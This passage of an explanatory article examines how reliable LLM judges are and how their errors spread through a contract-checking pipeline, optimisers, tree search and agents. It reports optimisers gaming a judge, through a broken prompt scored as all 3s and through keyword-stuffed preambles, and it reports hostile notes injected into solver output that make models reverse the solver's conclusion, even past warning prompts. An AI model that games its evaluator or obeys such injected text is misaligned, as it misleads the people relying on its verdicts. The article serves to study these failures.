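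Norman and colleagues also argue that raw agreement with human labels makes judges look better than they are. They prefer Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement between two raters for chance in much the same way as alpha. On MT-Bench, judges that agreed with people about 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48. The advice is sound, but chance can't explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement on three equally likely labels would give a kappa of about 0.78. The 85% figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, and if kappa includes them, the two numbers describe different sets of cases.

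In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Tiwari found the same split between repeatability and accuracy in small local models. LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both from 2024, each scored 300 answers three times on a scale of 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of answers, and Qwen did so on 92.3%. But the correlation with the average of nine human raters, where 1 would be perfect, was only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen. LLaMA's scores were 23 points too high on average and Qwen's about 10, so LLaMA was clearly less accurate than Qwen despite being more repeatable. The exact figures may not carry over to better writing, because the answers came from a tiny version of GPT-2.

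In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English, at least three times each. He pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data. The models came from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba, and the newest were Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. On the Portuguese essays, marked from 0 to 1,000, nine models met the study's standard for repeatable scores with a single call, and the other three needed two calls.

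The 12 judges' average marks nevertheless ranged from 30 points above the human marks, for Llama 3.3 70B, to 189 points below, for Sonnet 4.6. Their correlations with the human marks differed little, ranging from 0.47 to 0.56, because subtracting the same number of points from every essay leaves correlation unchanged. Such an offset does affect a program that compares each mark with a threshold. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays when the human marks would have passed them, and passed 1% that the human marks would have failed.

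Asking the judges again would not have fixed this. Sunkavalli concludes that repetition "sharpens a biased estimate", and setting the temperature to zero changed no judge's average by more than nine points. Adjusting Nova Lite's marks using 100 human-marked essays did help, but about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong. False rejects fell to 10% of all essays, while false accepts rose to 16%.

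The human marks for the Portuguese essays come from essay-correction websites, which supplied only one set of marks per essay, so some of those apparent errors may be the markers' own. The English essays provide a better check because two trained people marked each one. The two markers' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the gap between the harshest and most lenient models was 15% to 33%.

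### Yes-or-no questions

Most of this evidence concerns scores and comparisons, whereas the contract checker asks yes-or-no questions. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies how well a model gathers missing information over several turns, but in two of its tasks a second model has a role similar to the one here, as the oracle that answers the first model's questions.

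In one task, the game 20 Questions, the oracle knows a hidden target and answers "yes", "no" or "pass". The researchers asked the oracle each question three times at a temperature of 0.6. Qwen3-30B gave the same answer every time on about 95% of questions, and GPT-5-mini on about 92%. In the other task, which uses medical guidelines, the oracle decides whether a question corresponds to an item on a diagnostic pathway. When the researchers replayed identical inputs, GPT-5-mini repeated its answer 97% to 98% of the time and the larger GPT-5.4 about 94%. At least four in five of the changes were to or from "not sure", so the oracles seldom replaced one definite answer with another. The contract checker has to answer "yes" or "no" even when a clause is borderline.

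The oracles were also fairly accurate. A human annotator labelled 300 of the game's questions without seeing the oracles' answers, and the answers matched the labels 91% to 96% of the time. In a separate check, GPT-5-mini had an error rate of 0.1% on 1,669 turns where Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol had given the same definite answer. Requiring that agreement excludes most of the doubtful cases.

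In a manual audit of 200 answers on the medical task, 7% were clearly wrong and another 5% were debatable. In one error, the oracle matched a question about the type of hair loss to an item about how long the hair loss had lasted. GPT-5-mini, the oracle in the main experiments, changed its answer on less than 3% of replays, so most of these mistakes would probably recur if the program repeated the question.

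Some disagreements arise because the question is ambiguous. On the game question of whether a T-Rex is a living thing, Qwen3-30B and GPT-5-mini answered "no", while GPT-5.4 and the human annotator answered "yes". Both answers are defensible, depending on whether "living" means alive today. A question like this can be settled by defining the term, but not by calling the models more times.

### Measuring a judge

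Published rates vary too much by model and task for the contract company to rely on one. It can measure its own judge's rates in four steps, using the exact prompt, model version and settings the checker will use.

1. Collect clauses that a lawyer has labelled, with at least 100 uncapped and 100 capped. A random sample of 200 would contain only about 15 uncapped clauses. A judge that caught all 15 could still be missing up to 18% of such clauses in general, at 95% confidence. If it caught all of 100, the limit would be 3%.
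2. Send each question ten times with caching off, and record the flip rate for every clause as well as the average. Count the replies that the program can't read, too. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of gemini-2.5-pro's replies didn't yield a readable verdict, and he then required a fixed format.
3. Change things that shouldn't matter. Put the clause before the question instead of after it, and reword the question without altering the legal test. If the judge compares two candidates, swap them. Run each version ten times as well, so that ordinary flips don't pass for an effect of the wording.
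4. Compare the verdicts with the lawyer's labels. Report false accepts as a share of the verdicts on uncapped clauses, and false rejects as a share of the verdicts on capped ones.

A single accuracy figure would hide the most important errors. A judge that answered "no" to everything would have a flip rate of zero and correctly judge 92.5% of the clauses in a typical contract, but it would miss every uncapped one. Its kappa would be zero, which would reveal the problem. For less extreme judges, however, kappa still combines false accepts and false rejects into one number, and only the company knows how much worse missing a clause is than wasting ten minutes of a lawyer's time.

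The company can also use the repeated calls and the labels to separate persistent errors from varying ones. An error is almost certainly persistent if the judge gets the clause wrong in nine calls out of ten, and it probably varies if the judge is wrong in one or two. Ten calls aren't enough to classify a clause that the judge gets wrong four to six times, so the company should run more calls on those clauses.

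The company has to repeat the measurement when the model changes. In Sunkavalli's audit, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the marks on the same Portuguese essays by an average of 133 points. He estimates that rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays would usually have detected four of the five version changes he studied, and that detecting the smallest, a shift of 19 points, would have needed about 100 essays.

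## How a wrong verdict spreads through the loop

Suppose the company measures its judge and finds that 98% of its verdicts on single clauses are correct. The accuracy of the checker's final decisions depends on what the program does with those verdicts. A wrong verdict commonly leads to a wrong result in one of five ways, and we can use simple arithmetic to calculate how much damage each can do.

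### Needing every verdict to be right

The checker receives a correct description of a contract only if all 40 verdicts are correct. If each verdict has a 98% chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance of this is 0.98^40, or 45%. To get all 40 right in 95% of runs, the judge could average at most one error per 780 or so clauses.

Only some of the 55% of runs with an error end in a wrong decision. If every clause is properly capped, one false reject sends the contract to a lawyer, so the company would pay for a needless review of 55% of its faultless contracts. A contract with exactly one uncapped clause is approved only if the judge misses that clause and makes no false reject on the other 39, which happens about 0.9% of the time. The same judge would be dangerous in a program that approved a contract on finding a single clause that caps all liability. If a contract had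 no such clause, a false accept on any of its 40 clauses would get it approved, and this would happen to 55% of such contracts.

These figures change if errors cluster. Suppose one contract in 50 is a bad scan on which the judge gets every clause wrong, and it makes no mistakes on the rest. Its accuracy is still 98%, but now 98% of contracts have no errors. The checker's rules, by contrast, add errors by copying a wrong verdict to other clauses. If clause 17 had an adequate cap and the judge labeled it uncapped, the program would record clause 31 as uncapped too.

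Small errors across many verdicts can also add up. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give the example of a program that writes a string one letter at a time, using a and b but never c. A judge scores each partial string by the chance that a random continuation will avoid c, and the program picks letters in proportion to the scores. Suppose the judge overrates every string that has just ended in a by 10%. The program then picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%, a difference too small to notice in ten letters. In 10,000 letters it would write about 5,240 a's, while an unbiased program would hardly ever write more than 5,150. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance between the intended and actual output grows at least with the square root of the length, until it is about as large as it can be. They propose letting the program erase letters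 at random and write them again, and prove that for a broad class of errors this stops the damage from growing with length.

### Generating candidates until one passes

Now suppose the company adds a drafting tool. When the checker flags a clause, a model writes replacements, and the program uses the first one that the judge accepts as capped. Let q be the share of candidates that are right, t the chance that the judge accepts a right one, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. With q = 0.1, t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a batch of 1,000 candidates contains 100 right ones, of which the judge accepts 90, and 900 wrong ones, of which it accepts 45. Two thirds of the 135 accepted candidates are right. In general:

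share of accepted candidates that are right = qt / (qt + (1 − q)f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. More attempts make it more likely that the judge accepts something, but the accepted candidate is no more likely to be right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of ending with a right candidate within N attempts. If s is the chance that the judge accepts any one candidate, which is 0.135 here, that chance is:

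success = (qt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

| Attempts allowed | Success with f = 0.05 | Success with f = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 17% | 17% |
| 10 | 51% | 61% |
| 100 | 67% | almost 100% |

An engineer who tried the tool with one or two attempts would see no difference between this judge and one that never made a false accept.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) introduced the idea of this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write short programs, accepted those that passed a benchmark's original unit tests, and ran the accepted programs through a much larger set of tests. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the larger set more often. For several weak models, even the accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of retries could bring these models up to GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

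Stroebl and colleagues also counted the harm done by a wrong program that passes. When that harm was four times the benefit of a right program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing was free. When the harm was large enough, it was best to make no attempts. In the drafting tool's figures, two thirds of accepted clauses are right and one third are wrong, so at the same four-to-one ratio, accepting them would result in a net loss.

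A limit on attempts helps because tasks differ in difficulty. The program solves easy tasks within a few attempts, so the tasks that remain are mostly hard ones, where few candidates are correct. If q, the share of candidates that are correct, falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and the judge stays the same, the share of accepted candidates that are correct falls from 67% to 15%.

The verifiers in that study were fixed tests written by people. Iyengar applied the formula to language models, using published verdicts from eight judges, all from 2025 or earlier, on Llama 3.1 70B's answers to the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500. On average, a judge accepted 93.1% of the right answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. With those rates and q = 0.1, only 17% of what a drafting tool accepted would be right. The selected answers to the MATH-500 problems were right about 81% of the time because Llama solved most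 of the problems without help.

The false-accept rate also depends on which model writes the candidates. On a set of short programming tasks, Iyengar found that 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the standard tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. This is compatible with the findings of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, because a strong model writes few wrong programs. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests never fail a right program. Then about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's. A company that upgrades its drafting model should measure the judge's false-accept rate again, because the remaining mistakes will be harder to spot.

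If the judge returns a score, the company can raise the ceiling by requiring a higher score. Suppose a stricter threshold halves t to 0.45 but cuts f to a tenth, 0.005. The share of accepted clauses that are right rises from 67% to 91%, but the average number of attempts per accepted clause also rises, from about seven to 20. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that for most judges, accuracy approaches a limit as the threshold rises. The ratio of t to f among the very highest scores sets that limit. If some wrong answers score as high as the best right ones, no threshold can separate the two. The paper also proves that results from lenient thresholds can't predict the limit, and it shows two judges that perform alike on a school mathematics question at lenient thresholds but diverge at stricter ones.

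A wrong verdict can also affect later candidates if the company keeps accepted clauses in a library and shows them to the drafting model as examples. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical analysis of systems that search for new knowledge, treats stored mistakes as part of what shapes later candidates, so the same mistake keeps coming back. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the library gains more wrong clauses than right ones once fewer than about 5% of candidates are right. That can easily happen late in a search, when the easy solutions are already in the library.

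### Asking again after a rejection

Suppose a supplier resubmits a rejected clause unchanged, and the judge evaluates it independently each time, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting it. The chance that the clause passes at least once in 20 tries is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. This can happen without any dishonesty, since many programs retry automatically after a failure. Storing old verdicts blocks an identical clause, but a clause with even a comma moved would be judged again.

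The calculation assumes that the judge's errors vary from call to call. If the 5% rate instead means that the judge always passes one uncapped clause in 20 and never passes the others, then 20 tries let through no more uncapped clauses than one try does. Iyengar models the cases in between by giving each candidate its own chance of acceptance. If one uncapped clause in ten passes half the time and the rest never pass, the average is still 5%, but about 10% of uncapped clauses get through in 20 tries. The company can therefore judge how risky its retries are from the flip rates of individual clauses, but not from the average false-accept rate.

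Retries reduce false rejects. With t = 0.9, the judge rejects a good clause once in ten calls but twice in a row only once in a hundred, as long as these errors also vary from call to call. But a program that retries only after a rejection gives every wrong candidate the same extra chances to be accepted. In such a program, varying errors, which a vote could correct, do more harm than persistent ones.

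### A fact and its negation

If the checker has recorded clause 31 as both uncapped and not uncapped, any conclusion follows in two steps under classical logic. An "or" statement needs only one true part, so "clause 31 is uncapped or the contract is safe" is true because clause 31 is uncapped. But clause 31 is also not uncapped, so the other part must be true, and the contract is safe. The same two steps also prove that the contract is unsafe.

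Even an accurate judge can produce contradictory verdicts. Suppose a contract gives rise to ten pairs of questions, the two questions in each pair should have the same answer, and the judge has a 98% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others. The probability that one verdict in a pair is right and the other wrong is 2 × 0.98 × 0.02, or 3.9%. At least one of the ten pairs then conflicts in 33% of such contracts.

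A solver may give no sign that the stored facts contradict each other. To test whether liability is capped throughout a contract, a program typically has the solver search for a situation in which all the stored facts are true and liability is not capped. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no such situation exists, and the program reports that liability is capped. But no situation fits contradictory facts, so the solver also returns "unsatisfiable" when the program tests the opposite claim. The solver's reasoning is valid in both cases, so a separate proof checker would accept it.

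A programmer can catch this by first using the solver to check whether the facts alone are satisfiable. The check detects a contradiction but doesn't identify which verdict caused it. Simpler rule engines never take the step with "or", so a contradiction doesn't spread to unrelated facts, but they may still act on whichever of the two conflicting facts a rule reaches first.

### Stopping too early or not at all

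A loop that uses verdicts to decide when to stop can finish with a wrong result. *Terminal Symmetry as a Carrier of Asymmetric Process Knowledge* (2026), a study of programs that build something one checked step at a time, calls this "false certification". In its noise tests, the study distinguishes false accepts, which mark an invalid step as done, from false rejects, which change nothing.

Suppose a task has ten steps and half of all proposed steps are valid. If the judge accepts 5% of invalid steps and rejects no valid ones, each accepted step is valid with probability 0.5 / 0.525, or 95.2%. The loop reports success on every run, but 39% of runs contain at least one invalid step. If the judge instead rejects 5% of valid steps and accepts no invalid ones, every completed run is correct and needs only about one extra proposal.

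False rejects do this little harm only if they vary from one proposal to the next. In the noise tests, a given step in a given state always gets the same verdict, so proposing a wrongly rejected step again brings the same rejection. If that step were the only valid way to continue, the error would block the loop permanently.

Other loops switch back and forth between drafts. Suppose the drafting tool always shows the judge its current draft first and a rival second, and keeps the one the judge prefers. A judge that favours the second position would swap two equally good drafts forever, even if it always gave the same answer to the same prompt. A programmer might require the current draft to survive five comparisons in a row before the loop stops. If the judge chooses at random between two equally good drafts, that takes 62 comparisons on average, and chance still decides the winner.

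Noise can also end a search before it reaches a real improvement. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports six rounds of changes to a judge's instructions, each tested by counting how many of the judge's marks for 54 codebases matched reference marks. The first five rounds produced 25, 24, 25, 24 and 23 matches. Rerunning an unchanged test typically moved the result by up to one case, so most of these changes were no larger than noise. In the sixth round, the judge had to write its reasons before its mark, and the matches rose to 28. A program that stopped at the first round without progress would have stopped at the second and missed this gain. The reference marks are imperfect, since senior engineers marked only 15 codebases and a model tuned to match their marks supplied the other 39.

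### When the judge guides a search

In a tree search, wrong verdicts spread by several of these routes at once. The program extends partial solutions, has a judge score them, keeps the best few and repeats. A false reject permanently removes a branch, and a false accept makes the program spend later steps on a dead end.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) explains why adding branches can make the choice worse. It models each score as the branch's true value plus bias and random noise. Suppose one branch leads to the answer and its true value is one point higher than that of any dead end, and the noise has a standard deviation of one point. A single dead end outscores the good branch 24% of the time. With 20 dead ends, at least one outscores it 78% of the time. The judge is equally accurate in both cases,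 but the program always picks the highest score, and the highest of many noisy scores is likely to belong to a branch that the judge has overrated.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared guided search on mathematics problems with writing complete solutions without guidance. With one solution per problem, guided search did better, by more than 20 percentage points in one comparison. With 32, it did worse in every setting, by between 5 and almost 30 points on the two standard benchmarks. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches they examined, the judge had at some step discarded every branch that could still have led to the correct answer.

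That comparison favors plain sampling because Yu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions was right, whereas a program without an answer key would have to pick one. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) scored the single answer that each method submitted, averaged over 23 sets of problems. Writing eight full solutions and having the judge pick one gave 72.7%. The best guided searches generated far more text and reached 71% to 72%, which was not significantly different. One method that always extended the highest-scoring partial solution reached only 46%.

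The judge in that study was a process reward model, a language model trained to score reasoning steps. The correlation between its scores and whether the solution turned out right was about 0.5 when the solution was nearly complete, but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. A guided search has to make its most consequential cuts early, when the scores are least reliable. At least one of the eight full solutions was right in 79.8% of cases, so the judge missed some right answers even when scoring complete solutions.

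*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024) found that a judge needs at least 90% accuracy before tree search does much better than ranking finished answers. That threshold comes from particular tasks and old models, and a search can also fail for reasons other than the judge. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) reports that one common search method became less accurate beyond a moderate computing budget, and that with a different rule for choosing branches, the extra computing improved results. Joo and Klabjan also leave the judge unchanged. Their program keeps high-scoring branches that differ from one another, so that one overrated idea can't fill every place. This improved guided search by 17% to 35% on average.

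### How an optimiser finds the judge's mistakes

In the drafting tool, the model writes candidates without information about what the judge will accept. An optimiser, which repeatedly changes something to raise its score, adapts to what the judge accepts. It keeps a change that exploits the judge's errors as readily as a real improvement, and builds the next attempt on it. Suppose this raises the share of wrong candidates that pass from 5% to 50% and nothing else changes. The share of accepted candidates that are right then falls from two thirds to one sixth, even though the judge itself is the same.

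Wahi ran optimisers for months on contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. In an early prototype, one model marked codebases from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote the first one's instructions to bring its marks closer to human ones. At first, the marks differed from the human ones by an average of 0.96 points. One rewrite replaced the marking rubric with a placeholder, so the first model returned unstructured prose without any marks. The software that read its replies found no marks and recorded a 3 for everything without reporting an error. The average error fell to 0.92, so the program promoted the broken instructions as the best version so far. A person discovered the problem in an audit.

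Giving every codebase a 3 can produce a smaller average error than a real judge does, because human marks tend to lie near the middle. If people give four codebases 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a generous judge gives them 4, 4, 4 and 5, the judge is off by 1.25 on average. A 3 for all four is off by only 0.5 on average, although identical marks can't show which codebase is better.

The fault in this case was in the software that filled in the missing marks, so the case is evidence about scores in general more than about model judges. In another of Wahi's cases, the weakness was in the judge itself. It compared an agent's explanations of contract defects with those of human reviewers and gave too much weight to certain key terms. The optimiser learned to begin every explanation with a standard preamble full of those terms. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding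 defects.

Wrong labels can do lasting damage in the same way. An import error marked one contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge scored this as a mistake, so the optimiser deleted the agent's tax rules. The agent then did worse on every later contract with the same defect, whereas in a single evaluation the bad label would only have lowered its score by one point.

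Wahi's paper is a field report with test suites of 9 to 100 cases. Most results come from single runs, and the paper can't show how often such failures occur elsewhere. But the failures it describes show that an optimiser with access only to the judge's scores can exploit it. Wahi concluded that fixed checks should be able to overrule the judge.

### What a solver's proof leaves out

Some programs give the decisive question to a solver, so no language model judges that step. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, divide such a program into three parts. A model translates the question into logic, the solver decides it, and a model reports the result to the user. The solver can also return a certificate, a proof that a small separate program can check. If that checker is sound, the solver's decision is reliable, but the certificate doesn't show that the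 translation or the report is correct.

The model could easily mistranslate clause 17. If it writes "liability is at most one year's fees" and drops the exception for confidentiality, the solver can prove that the supplier will never owe more than one year's fees. That conclusion follows from the formula but is false under the contract. Huang and Deng cite an experiment in which a strong model of its time translated only 38 of 150 mathematical statements perfectly. That model is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how often current models make such errors.

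Their own experiment assumes a faithful translation and tests whether models correctly report the solver's result. They gave five open models small logical formulas with the solver's checked result and asked each to state the conclusion. Without any misleading text, the models reversed only four of 240 results, all from Llama 3.1 8B. If a program's translations were right 95% of the time and its reports were this reliable, users would get the right answer in about 93% of cases.

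The researchers then added hostile text, either inside the formula or in a note beside it. A note might say, for example, that the result came from an outdated version of the problem. The models now reversed 61% of the results. In 57% of those reversals, the report quoted the solver's result correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion, so a monitor that only compared the quoted result with the solver's would have missed the error. A prompt warning the models not to trust such text cut the reversals to 14%, but a note written to defeat the warning raised them to 43%. The models were all small enough to run on one desktop computer, and these rates may not apply to the leading commercial models. The attack is realistic for the contract checker, though, because the supplier writes the text that the model reads.

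When the answer follows directly from the solver's result, the program can eliminate errors in the report by printing the conclusion itself and leaving the model to write only the explanation. Translation errors have no similar remedy, because the solver doesn't receive the contract and can't compare the formula with it. Huang and Deng suggest that human reviewers spend their time checking the translation instead of rechecking the proof.

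## What changing verdicts do to the repeatability of agents

In its basic form, the contract checker asks the same 40 questions on every run, so a changed verdict can alter its conclusions but not its next question. An *agent* has no such list, and a model picks each action, such as running a search or sending an email, after reading the result of the previous one. Suppose the company rebuilds its checker as an agent. If the judge returns "yes" for clause 17, the agent looks for clauses that adopt that clause's terms, finds the indemnity in clause 31, drafts replacements for both and emails them to the supplier. If the judge returns "no", the agent moves on to clause 18 and never asks the questions about the indemnity and the drafts.

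*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) documents such a split in programming agents. The study collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, by combining three models with two agent programs and two temperature settings and repeating each task ten times with each combination. One task was to add a method to the web framework Django. At temperature zero, two runs of Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens. In one run, the model then wrote that it would search for a particular class. It searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and failed. In the other, the model wrote that it would check the source code, searched the whole directory and succeeded.

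A single pair of runs can't show that the wording decided the outcome, because the failed run also made other choices. But early splits were typical. For one of the other models, the median split came at the fifth token at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature zero. Temperature zero delayed the split but didn't make overall scores steadier, and it cut that model's success rate from 31% to 20%.

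### Same answer, same actions, same effect

Two runs of an agent can match in their final answer, their sequence of actions, or their effects on the world, such as which emails they send and which records they change. Runs that give the same answer can still differ in their actions, their effects, or both.

Two runs of the contract checker can be much less likely to agree on every clause than on any one clause. Suppose each clause gets its less common verdict in 2% of runs, independently of the other clauses. By the earlier formula for two calls, two runs then disagree on any one clause 3.9% of the time. The probability that they agree on all 40 clauses is 0.9608^40, or about 20%.

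Whether the final decision also changes depends on the contract. If three clauses are uncapped and the common verdicts are right, practically every run finds at least one of them and sends the contract to a lawyer, though the list of clauses the lawyer gets usually differs between runs. If all the clauses are capped, a run approves the contract only when all 40 verdicts are "no", which happens 45% of the time. Two runs then reach the same decision 51% of the time, about as often as two coin tosses match.

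In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) compared agents' decisions and actions across repeated runs on invented finance cases. In one task, agents investigated faulty data records and chose whether to repair, quarantine or escalate each one. Over three runs per case, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision every time on 84% of the 50 cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. Some of these differences were harmless, such as making two independent lookups in reverse order, but on 44% of cases the runs used different sets of tools. In a case about a trade with a negative price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one called the tool that alerts a person. The tool was simulated, but in a real company that call could have led someone to work on the problem.

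The reverse also happened on three cases in a second task, where a small OpenAI model called the same tools in the same order in all eight runs but reached different decisions.

The 84% may be too high, because the software recorded "quarantine" whenever it couldn't read a decision, and the logs don't show which cases this affected. The share of cases in which all runs agree also falls as the number of runs grows. If an agent makes its usual decision 90% of the time and one other decision the rest of the time, three runs all agree in 73% of cases, but eight runs all agree in only 43%. Khatchadourian ran hosted models three times and local models eight times, so the percentages for the two groups are not comparable.

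### When the action is a medical order

An agent's effects are harder to compare than its answers, because two requests can look different and do the same thing. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Same Patient, Different Order*, which studies agents that place clinical orders for tests, medicines and referrals. They gave 50 tasks to two small open models, at two temperatures and five times each, and compared the orders themselves.

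With Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0.7, the agent placed an order in at least one run on 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs on all 43. On 26 tasks, some runs placed an order and others placed none. On 28, the orders differed in content, such as the type of test, the recorded value or the dose. For a patient with a blood pressure of 118/77, one run filed "118/77" under the code for the upper reading, while another filed 118 and a third filed 77 under the code for the lower reading.

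The benchmark's pass-or-fail score didn't capture much of this. On 22 of the 43 tasks, all five runs failed, so they got the same score even though their orders differed. On 12 tasks, different runs sent their orders to different addresses on the record server. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent an identical order to both kinds of address, the server accepted it at one and rejected it at the other. The benchmark doesn't pass orders on to the server. It reports every readable order to the agent as successful, so an agent that used the wrong address saw no error that would prompt it to try again.

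Both models are weak, and when an agent passed a task on every run, its orders never differed medically between runs. The study therefore shows that agents can fail in different ways, but not whether a capable agent's orders would also vary when it succeeds. Temperature clearly mattered. At 0.05, Llama's orders differed on 11 of the 21 tasks where it placed any. In a separate test at temperature zero, each model always repeated its text when the server handled no other requests. When other requests shared the server, four of 12 test setups produced more than one text, as the earlier account of batching would predict.

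### Counting successes over several runs

Benchmarks usually report the average share of tasks that an agent completes, which doesn't show whether it completes the same tasks each time. Two other figures do. *pass@k* is the share of tasks on which at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the share on which all k succeed. For a task on which each run independently succeeds with probability p:

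pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Two agents can both complete 60% of tasks on average but differ in how repeatable their results are. A steady agent always succeeds on the same 60% and always fails on the rest, so its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 60%. An erratic agent has a 60% chance on every task, which gives it a pass@3 of 94% and a pass^3 of 22%. The gap between pass@3 and pass^3 is zero when results never change, and it widens as more tasks can either succeed or fail. If an engineer runs every task exactly three times, the gap is the share of tasks with mixed results.

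When a task has been run more than k times, researchers average over every possible group of k runs. If seven of ten runs succeed, 35 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the task's pass^3 score is 29%. All but one of the groups contain at least one success, so its pass@3 score is 99%.

In *ORAgentBench*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave agents 107 planning problems from fields such as transport and healthcare. For each problem, the agent had to write a program that produced a plan, and a fixed validator checked whether the plan obeyed the rules and was good enough. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on every problem.

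| Difficulty | Tasks | Average success | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 39.6% | 56.3% | 21.9% |
| Medium | 41 | 28.5% | 43.9% | 14.6% |
| Hard | 34 | 13.7% | 32.4% | 2.9% |

The agent solved 47 of the 107 tasks at least once but only 14 every time, so the result changed between runs on 33 tasks, nearly a third of the total. The paper calls the variation between runs modest because the average scores moved little. Both descriptions are accurate, since new failures on some tasks can offset new successes on others.

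A company can reach the pass@3 figure only if it can tell which of three attempts is right, and a judge that accepts wrong attempts can't reliably do that. For an agent that acts without supervision, pass^k is more relevant. It falls quickly for erratic agents, but not to zero if some tasks are easy. On τ-bench, which introduced pass^k, GPT-4o's score fell from 60% for one run to 25% for succeeding on all eight. If each run of every task had an independent 60% chance of success, the score would have fallen to 1.7%, so GPT-4o must have been reliable on some tasks.

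Individual answers can also change while the total stays steady. In *MemCode*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a system that extracts facts from long conversations and later answers questions about them. In six runs at temperature zero with GPT-4o-mini, it got between 1,199 and 1,212 of 1,540 questions right, a range of less than one percentage point. The paper doesn't report how often individual answers changed, but the totals allow a rough estimate. A question with probability p of a right answer adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the total, and the probability that one of two runs gets it right and the other gets it wrong is 2p(1 − p). The expected number of questions that change between two runs is therefore twice the variance, or about 57 questions (4%). Six runs give only a loose estimate of the variance, and the calculation assumes that questions change independently, which is doubtful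 when many of them draw on the same stored facts.

### Disagreement as a warning

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, examined which parts of a run change when an agent repeats a task. Six models each did 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1.0, using simulated tools that always gave the same output for the same input. To score how similar two runs were, Yagubyan counted the edits needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, divided by the length of the longer list, and subtracted the result from 1. If one run makes four calls and another skips one of them, the score is 0.75. The average score was 0.87. The arguments passed to the tools, such as search terms and dates, overlapped less, averaging 0.69, and the final messages were identical in under 5% of cases.

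In 60% of the pairs that diverged, the first difference came within the first two steps. Vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" made runs less alike, with an overlap in details of 0.52, compared with 0.72 for clearer tasks.

When a model's runs used very similar sequences of tools, 90% were correct, compared with 61% when the sequences varied more. Differences in the details did not predict failure, and Yagubyan calls them benign, which goes too far for an agent that sends emails. On one task, the scoring rules checked only that a message went to Alice and mentioned 3pm, so a message telling her that the meeting was no longer at 3pm would have passed.

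Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested whether such disagreement can expose wrong answers. The agents used ReAct, a common design in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. They could search a small set of articles, read one, or give an answer. Four models answered 200 questions ten times each at temperature 0.7, and on average took 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per question. Depending on the model, answers were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions with one or two sequences, and 41% to 65% on questions with four or more. Question difficulty explains part of this gap. After Mehta controlled for it, the link between more sequences and lower accuracy remained for three models but disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

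Taking the majority answer from three runs improved accuracy by no more than two percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy for three of the models from 74–82% to about 88%, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. Gemini 3 Pro gained only about one point. Withholding answers helps only if someone else can handle the remaining questions, and it can't catch an error that all three runs share. On 5.5% to 10% of questions, an agent kept to one or two sequences of actions and its majority answer was still marked wrong. Some of those answers were right, because the scoring compared text and could reject a different spelling of a name.

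The contract company can send withheld questions to its lawyers, but it should withhold individual clauses rather than whole contracts. If each clause gets its rare verdict in 2% of runs, three runs disagree on 5.9% of clauses, or about two per contract, which a lawyer can read quickly. If the company instead withheld every contract that had a clause with mixed verdicts, 91% of contracts would go to a lawyer.

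### How much of the variation comes from the judge

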